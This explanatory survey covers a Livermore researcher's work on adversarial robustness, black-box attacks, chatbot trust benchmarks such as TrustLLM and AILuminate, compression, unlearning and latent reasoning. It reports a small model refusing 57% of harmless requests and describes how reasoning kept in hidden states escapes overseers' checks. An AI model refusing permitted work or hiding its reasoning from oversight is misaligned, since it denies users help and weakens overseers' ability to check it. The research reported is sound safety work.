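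In April 2026, RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, still ranked the 73.71% network first. MeanSparse, a rival, adds a filtering step to that same network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but attacks that work around the added step cut its score to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, is a stronger challenge. It reports 74.97% with a different type of network and much longer training. The leaderboard does not list this result, and the paper compares it with the older record of 71.07%. Even if the result holds up, it is just over one point above 73.71%.

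### Language models and models that see

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked models of 7.6 million to 14 billion weights by adding a short string of text to the input, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on spam, a model of 6.7 billion weights did worse than one of 124 million.

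Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% at every model size. The attacker still had the advantage, because when the defender doubled the computation used for training, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the computation. That advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that it could eventually shift to defenders. However, no model reliably resisted the attack when the added text moved from the end of the input to the beginning.

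For models that combine pictures and text, the timing of adversarial training matters. Earlier teams briefly retrained CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, on attacked ImageNet pictures after its original training was finished. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues, including Kailkhura, attacked the images from the start of training on web-scale data. When attacks changed pixel values by up to 4/255, their model classified 60.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier robust model and 0% for the original CLIP. On unaltered pictures it scored 74.8%, close to the original's 76.6%.

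On photographs of cars, the new model scored 88.0% under attack, compared with 12.7% for an earlier model. On satellite images it scored only 5.0%, less than some of the earlier models. It is also larger than the earlier models and was trained on different data, so the timing of the attacks may not explain the whole gain. Wang and colleagues tested only attacks on the picture, and these defences do not protect such a model from attacks through its text.

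A later Livermore study, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), tested whether extra reasoning when a model is used could make up for weak training, and found that it mostly helps models that are already robust. On 200 attacked pictures, asking the model to reason step by step raised accuracy from 62.0% to 73.0% for the most robust model and from 38.0% to 44.5% for one with no adversarial training. The second gain was not significant under the team's strict test, but with so few pictures the difference between the two gains is not clear.

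A harsher experiment showed the difference between the models more clearly. The attacker had full access to the model, and the team repeated an instruction to trust the written description over the picture. Five repetitions raised the number of steps a successful attack needed from 25 to 63 for the robust model, and from 6 to 7 for the undefended one. According to the paper, Kailkhura proposed studying how attacks differ between models of varying robustness, and helped with the design and the writing.

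### Testing a model from the outside

Adversarial training and the strongest attacks both need gradients, which normally require access to the network's weights. A tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs can estimate them instead. This is called zeroth-order optimization, and Kailkhura has worked on it since at least 2018. One common estimator is

*g* = (*d*/*μ*)[*f*(*x* + *μu*) − *f*(*x*)]*u*

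where *f* is the quantity to raise or lower, *d* the number of input values, *u* a random direction of length 1 and *μ* a small step. If the output rises after a step in direction *u*, the estimate points that way, in proportion to the rise. A single estimate is very noisy, so the tester averages many.

The alternative is to change one value at a time. For *f*(*x*) = *x*² at *x* = 3, a step of 0.01 gives (9.0601 − 9)/0.01 = 6.01, and the true gradient is 6. This method is accurate but slow, since one gradient for a CIFAR-10 picture takes 3,073 runs of the model. With either estimate, a tester can run the step-by-step attack described above on a model whose internals are hidden. In *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization*, Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2018) reduced the noise in such estimates and used them to create adversarial examples for a network they treated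 as a black box. If such an attack fails, that is only weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker with the weights has better information.

*DeepZero* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to training a network from scratch without computing any gradients directly. This is harder because a network has far more weights than a picture has colour values. The team changed weights one at a time but estimated gradients for only a fraction of them in each round, reused intermediate results and spread the runs over many processors. On CIFAR-10 they trained a ResNet-20 to nearly the accuracy of ordinary training, which no earlier method of this kind had done. However, a ResNet-20 has roughly 270,000 weights, more than a thousand times fewer than the record network. The method may be more practical for systems with a part that engineers cannot differentiate. The team improved on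 earlier methods by 10% to 20% in two such cases, a certified defence for a sealed model and a network that corrects errors in a physics simulation.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

If training cannot remove all errors, it helps to know which answers to doubt. A classifier usually gives a confidence with each answer, and it is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

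Suppose a model gives 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. A model with a low calibration error is not necessarily useful. For example, a model that guesses between two equally common classes and assigns 50% confidence to every guess is perfectly calibrated.

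Developers can correct a trained model's confidence with a small set of labelled examples. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by one number before converting them into probabilities. It needs little data and never changes which answer ranks first, but one number cannot fix every pattern of error. More flexible methods need more data and may change the top answer. In *Mix-n-Match* (2020), Zhang, Kailkhura and Han combined methods to get the advantages of both.

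One of their combinations takes a weighted average of the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled ones and an even spread over all the classes. Suppose a ten-class network gives its top answer 95%, temperature scaling reduces this to 80%, and the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The new confidence is 0.095 + 0.64 + 0.01, or about 75%. The top answer stays the same because none of the three sets of probabilities ranks another class above it. They also showed that the usual grouped measure can mislead when there are few test examples, and proposed a smoother estimate that does not depend on where the groups begin and end.

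These corrections hold only while new inputs resemble the examples used to make them. *Anomalous Example Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) surveys ways to detect inputs that do not, whether they are accidental oddities or deliberate attacks. *MimicGAN* (Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2020) instead tries to repair such inputs. It learns to imitate an unknown corruption, such as missing pixels, while searching for the clean picture that best explains the damaged one.

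*Leveraging Uncertainty from Deep Learning for Trustworthy Materials Discovery Workflows* (2020), by Zhang, Kailkhura and Han, applies these ideas to classifying materials from electron microscope images. It uses the network's uncertainty to estimate how much training data a target accuracy would require, to refer confusing images to a person, and to detect changes in how a material was made or imaged. How well referral works depends on how reliable the network's confidence is. In the example of 100 answers, sending the 40 less confident ones to an expert would raise accuracy on the rest from 71% to 75%, still far below the model's 90% confidence.

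Knowing how uncertain a model is does not help a scientist decide what to try next. *Explainable Deep Learning for Uncovering Actionable Scientific Insights for Materials Discovery and Design* (Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) therefore pairs a predictive network with an image generator that can vary features a materials scientist controls, such as crystal size. Changing a feature produces a new image, and the network's prediction for that image suggests how the material's properties would change. This shows how the network behaves, so only a laboratory experiment can confirm that the material behaves the same way. The earlier *A Spectral Approach for the Design of Experiments* (Kailkhura, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for choosing which experiments to run. It spreads a limited number of trials evenly over the possible settings, with enough randomness to avoid a regular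 grid, which can miss repeating patterns.

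## What did the tests of language models and compressed models find?

Nobody can yet certify a chatbot's replies, so researchers ask it questions and score the answers. Kailkhura co-wrote two large studies of this kind, both from early 2024. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested.

### Sixteen models from 2023

*TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on more than 30 sets of questions. It named eight dimensions of trust but scored only six: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics, which covers moral judgement and awareness of emotions. It left out transparency and accountability because both are hard to test. Kailkhura is one of more than 60 authors, but is not among the 14 credited with a major contribution.

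GPT-4 was the best at recognising stereotypes, with an accuracy of only 65%. On other tests the models differed enormously:

| Test | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stereotyped statements | 0.5% | nearly 60% |
| Declines questions outside what it was trained to handle | over 80% | 0.4% |
| Keeps its meaning when the question contains small errors (100% = identical) | 97.64% | 88% |
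| Matches people's views on using private information (1 = perfect match) | 0.665 | below 0 |

Many models were also too cautious. Llama2-7b, a small model from Meta, refused 57% of a set of harmless requests. The study's rankings show a trade-off between resisting misuse and answering harmless requests. The three Llama 2 models ranked first, second and fourth at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, but none ranked in the top eight at answering harmless requests. Vicuna-33b ranked first at answering harmless requests but missed the top eight on jailbreaks, toxic language and misuse. A model can do well on one kind of test by refusing more often, or on the other by complying more often, so neither score means much without the other.

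Closed models, which only their owners can run, generally did better than open ones, which anyone can download. Kailkhura told LLNL that companies' investment in development could explain the gap. The comparison was uneven because it included four closed models and twelve open ones, most of them small. Sun and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to be more trustworthy, so some of the gap may reflect ability. Llama 2, an open model, beat the closed models on many tasks.

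A year later, *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed, with some open models matching or surpassing the leading closed ones. Most models scored fairly well overall, but needless refusals persisted. The study replaced fixed question sets, which go out of date as new models appear, with software that gathers fresh material, builds test questions from it and varies their wording. Yue Huang had also helped lead TrustLLM, but Kailkhura was not an author of the newer study.

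### From a list of hazards to a grade

TrustLLM ranks models, but a company choosing a chatbot may want a simple grade, like a car's star rating. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium known for its tests of computing speed, set out to provide one. Its first attempt was *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which has about a hundred authors, including Kailkhura.

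The group listed 13 categories of hazard and wrote tests for seven: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, and hate. It then imagined three users: a typical adult, someone with malicious intentions, and someone at risk of self-harm. None of them knows any tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

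The group wrote the prompts by combining 725 short phrases describing harmful activities or opinions with 32 templates. One template states an opinion and adds "Don't you agree?" Of the 43,090 resulting prompts, 63% concern hate, because the templates for that category repeat the same phrases for many groups of people.

Thirteen models answered every prompt, producing 560,170 responses. That is too many for people to read, so another language model, Llama Guard, checked each response and flagged 4.8% as unsafe.

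The last step turns the share of unsafe responses into one of five grades. A model is graded "low risk" in a category if no more than 0.1% of its responses are unsafe. The other grades depend on a reference model, which is whichever of three good open models performed worst in that category. For violent crimes, the reference model gave unsafe responses 0.5% of the time, so a model at 0.25% or below would be "moderate-low risk" and one at 2% or above would be "high risk". A model's overall grade is its worst grade across the seven categories. Five models were graded high risk, four moderate and four moderate-low. Vidgen and colleagues withheld the models' names and warned against using this version to judge a model's safety.

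To check Llama Guard's accuracy, three people labelled 1,320 of the responses, half of them flagged and half not. They judged only 358 of the 660 flagged responses to be unsafe, but also found 88 unsafe responses among the 660 that Llama Guard had passed. The group weighted these results by how common each verdict was, estimated the overall accuracy at about 85%, and considered that good enough for a trial version.

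If the rate of 88 unsafe responses in 660 passed ones held across the whole set, about 15% of all responses were unsafe, three times the share that Llama Guard flagged. Llama Guard would then have caught only about one in six unsafe responses. An evaluator that passed everything would also have been right about 85% of the time, so the accuracy figure offers little reassurance. The estimate is rough because the group spread its sample across models and hazards instead of drawing it at random. Even so, errors of this size make it hard to trust grades that depend on differences of a fraction of a percentage point.

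### The full version

The group's successor to the trial version is a benchmark that companies are meant to use. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0, and Kailkhura is not on their author list. The main changes are these:

| | v0.5 (2024) | AILuminate v1.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard categories tested | 7 | 12 |
| Prompts | 43,090, all public | 24,000, half of them reserved for official grading and kept secret |
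| Simulated users | None knows any tricks | Some try simple tricks, such as posing as a safety researcher |
| Evaluator | Llama Guard alone | Several models together, details secret |
| Reference | Worst of three good open models | Worse of the two best small open models |
| Overall grade | Worst grade in any category | Based on all responses together |
| Grades | Low risk to high risk | Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair, Poor |

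The new categories include privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content and specialised advice, such as medical or legal. Keeping the official prompts and the evaluator secret makes cheating harder, because a developer who had them could train a model to pass the prompts or use the evaluator to filter out every response that would lose marks. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the evaluator.

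A model still earns an Excellent grade only if at most 0.1% of its responses break the rules. The other grades depend on how its share of such responses compares with the reference share. A model is Very Good at up to half the reference share, Good between half and 1.5 times, Fair up to three times, and Poor above that.

Pooling the responses makes a good overall grade easier to get. Suppose the reference breaks the rules in 1% of its responses in every category. A model that does so in 6% of its responses on weapons and 0.5% in each of the other eleven categories averages 0.96%. It gets a Good overall despite a Poor for weapons. Under the old rule, its overall grade would have been Poor, the grade of its worst category. AILuminate also reports a grade for each category, which a buyer would need to read.

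Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator error the largest source of uncertainty. They designed the evaluator to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it often flags safe ones. They argue that this does little harm to the grades because it also raises the reference model's score. That argument does not apply to the top grade, Excellent, which has a fixed threshold of 0.1%, or 12 responses on the 12,000 official prompts. A perfectly safe model would miss that grade if the evaluator wrongly flagged 13 responses.

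The test also covers only single exchanges, so it does not measure whether a user could lead a model to a dangerous answer over a long conversation. Ghosh and colleagues expect an expert attacker who adapts to a particular model would get far more unsafe responses. The prompts and scoring rules follow American English and American norms, although the group planned versions in French, Hindi and Simplified Chinese.

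*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) grew out of a list of flaws in v0.5 that could give people a false sense of safety, along with the fixes adopted for AILuminate. The list got longer after those fixes, as people found more ways such tests can mislead.

### Does compression make models less trustworthy?

A grade applies to the exact model tested. Many people instead run a compressed copy, which needs less memory and answers faster. Compression can remove some of the model's weights (pruning) or store each weight with fewer bits (quantization).

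Livermore's work on compressed models began with image classifiers. The "lottery ticket" idea is that a large network already contains a much smaller one that performs about as well, and that pruning, or removing weights, can find it. James Diffenderfer and Kailkhura extended this idea in *Multi-Prize Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021). They obtained an accurate network by pruning one with random weights and reducing each remaining weight to a single bit. Its accuracy came mostly from the choice of which weights to keep, rather than from adjusting the weights as in normal training.

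In *A Winning Hand* (2021), Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, including Kailkhura, found that compressing a network by suitable pruning can make it more robust to distribution shift. The result depends on how the pruning is done, so a smaller network is not necessarily more robust.

The results for language models were different. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), which Kailkhura also co-authored, applied five compression methods to leading models of the time and measured several dimensions of trustworthiness. Quantization to 4 bits left trustworthiness about the same, while pruning half the weights damaged it significantly. Quantization to 4 bits also saves more memory. A model with 13 billion 16-bit weights takes up 26 gigabytes. Pruning half the weights reduces that to 13 gigabytes at best, while storing them all in 4 bits reduces it to 6.5.

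Going down to 3 bits significantly reduced trustworthiness. Removing a bit halves the number of values a weight can take. If weights run from −1 to 1 in equal steps, 8 bits allow 256 values about 0.008 apart, 4 bits allow 16 values about 0.13 apart, and 3 bits allow eight values about 0.29 apart. Rounding errors therefore more than double from 4 bits to 3, while the model in the example shrinks by only another 1.6 gigabytes.

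According to LLNL, moderate quantization sometimes improved a model's ethics and fairness scores, and 4-bit models did better than 8-bit ones on some tasks. The same level of compression could improve a model's results on ethics and worsen them on privacy. Hong and colleagues stress that ordinary performance tests do not reveal the added risk. A developer who checks only whether the compressed model still answers questions correctly could miss a loss of safety or privacy.

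Later work supports the main finding. Zhichao Xu and colleagues (2024) also found that quantization mostly preserves a model's existing biases, while pruning quickly makes things worse. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) examines how trustworthiness is affected by low-rank compression, which replaces a large table of weights with two thin ones whose product approximates it. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, while two tables of 4,096 by 512 have 4.2 million in total. The paper still described the trade-off between efficiency and trustworthiness as "underexplored".

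### Making a model forget

If a test shows that a model reveals private data or dangerous instructions, its developer could retrain it without that material, but retraining a large model is very expensive. Unlearning tries to get the same result by adjusting the finished model. Most methods minimise a sum of two losses:

*L*(*θ*) = *L*_forget(*θ*) + *λL*_retain(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights. The first loss falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the unwanted material, and the second rises if the model gets worse at everything else. The number *λ* sets the balance between the two losses. The model also forgets useful things if *λ* is too small, and it can still reproduce the unwanted material if *λ* is too large.

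Methods differ mainly in the first term. One reverses ordinary training by penalising the model for predicting the unwanted text well. Another trains the model to prefer a different answer, such as a refusal.

In *SOUL* (2024), Jinghan Jia, Sijia Liu and colleagues, including Kailkhura, kept these losses but changed the method of minimising them. Standard training uses the gradient, the slope of the loss for each weight. A second-order method also estimates the curvature, or how quickly that slope changes, and divides the slope by it. If the loss is 50*a*² + 0.5*b*² and both weights are 1, the slopes are 100 and 1, so an ordinary step moves *a* 100 times as far as *b*. A step small enough to suit *a* barely moves *b*. The curvatures are also 100 and 1, so dividing by them moves each weight by 1, and both reach the minimum in one step.

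Real networks have far too many weights for an exact calculation of curvature, so SOUL builds on Sophia, an existing optimizer that uses a rough estimate and caps the size of each step in case the estimate is poor. Influence methods also divide by curvature, to estimate how a model's weights would have differed without certain training examples. SOUL makes many small corrections, while those methods usually make one large one. On TOFU, a test in which models must forget facts about invented people, models trained with SOUL forgot more effectively than those given first-order training and stayed useful on other material. Knowledge that a model seems to have unlearned can still return, for instance after further training.

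### Two training methods from 2025

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025), by Brian Bartoldson, Kailkhura and colleagues, describes a system for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, receives a reward for each and learns to write better ones. One use of the system is to generate diverse new attacks for safety tests. Fixed prompts soon become stale, and a supply of new attacks would make the tests harder to game.

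Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever earns the highest reward, and it can end up writing near-copies of one good response. Trajectory balance instead aims to produce each response in proportion to its reward. In its simplest form, the loss for a response *y* is

(log *Z* + log *π*(*y*) − log *R*(*y*))²

where *π*(*y*) is the model's chance of writing *y*, *R*(*y*) is its reward and *Z* is the total reward of all possible responses. Suppose there are only three, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1. The loss is zero when the model writes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If it writes the first 90% of the time and the others 5% each, the losses are 0.16, 3.21 and 0.48. The second response, which is good but neglected, produces the strongest correction.

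The loss also works for responses that an older copy of the model wrote, so the model can be trained while new responses are being generated. Some processors continually add responses to a shared store, and another uses them to update the model, favouring recent responses or those with high rewards. Standard methods need responses from the current model and lose time waiting for them. Bartoldson and colleagues report training at least four times as fast, with better results than strong existing methods, on school mathematics, matching people's preferences and automated red-teaming, in which one model searches for prompts that make another misbehave.

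The second method changes how a model reasons. Most reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Jonas Geiping, Sean McLeish and colleagues, including Kailkhura, trained a model that reasons longer by running the same block of layers repeatedly. Each pass refines the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, and the model turns that state into words only after the last pass.

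The model has 3.5 billion weights and was trained on 800 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), running up to 50 passes improved its results on reasoning tests and brought its computation up to that of a model with 50 billion weights. The extra passes take time because they must run one after another, and they take memory because the usual way of running such models stores separate results for each pass. A block of four layers run 50 times needs as much of this storage as 200 ordinary layers. Geiping and colleagues call their model a proof of concept and trained only one at full scale.

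The safety objection is that nobody can read this reasoning. When a model writes out its steps, a person or a second model can check them for a mistake or a plan to cheat. They can't check a list of numbers this way, and a test like AILuminate would evaluate only the final answer.

Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reaches its answer, because the model may take a different route from the one it describes. But it gives an overseer something to check against the answer, and no method yet does the same for reasoning in hidden states. Researchers can measure those states directly. Geiping and colleagues found that the number of passes before the state settles depends on the context. This could show an overseer where the model does the most computation, but not what it is computing.
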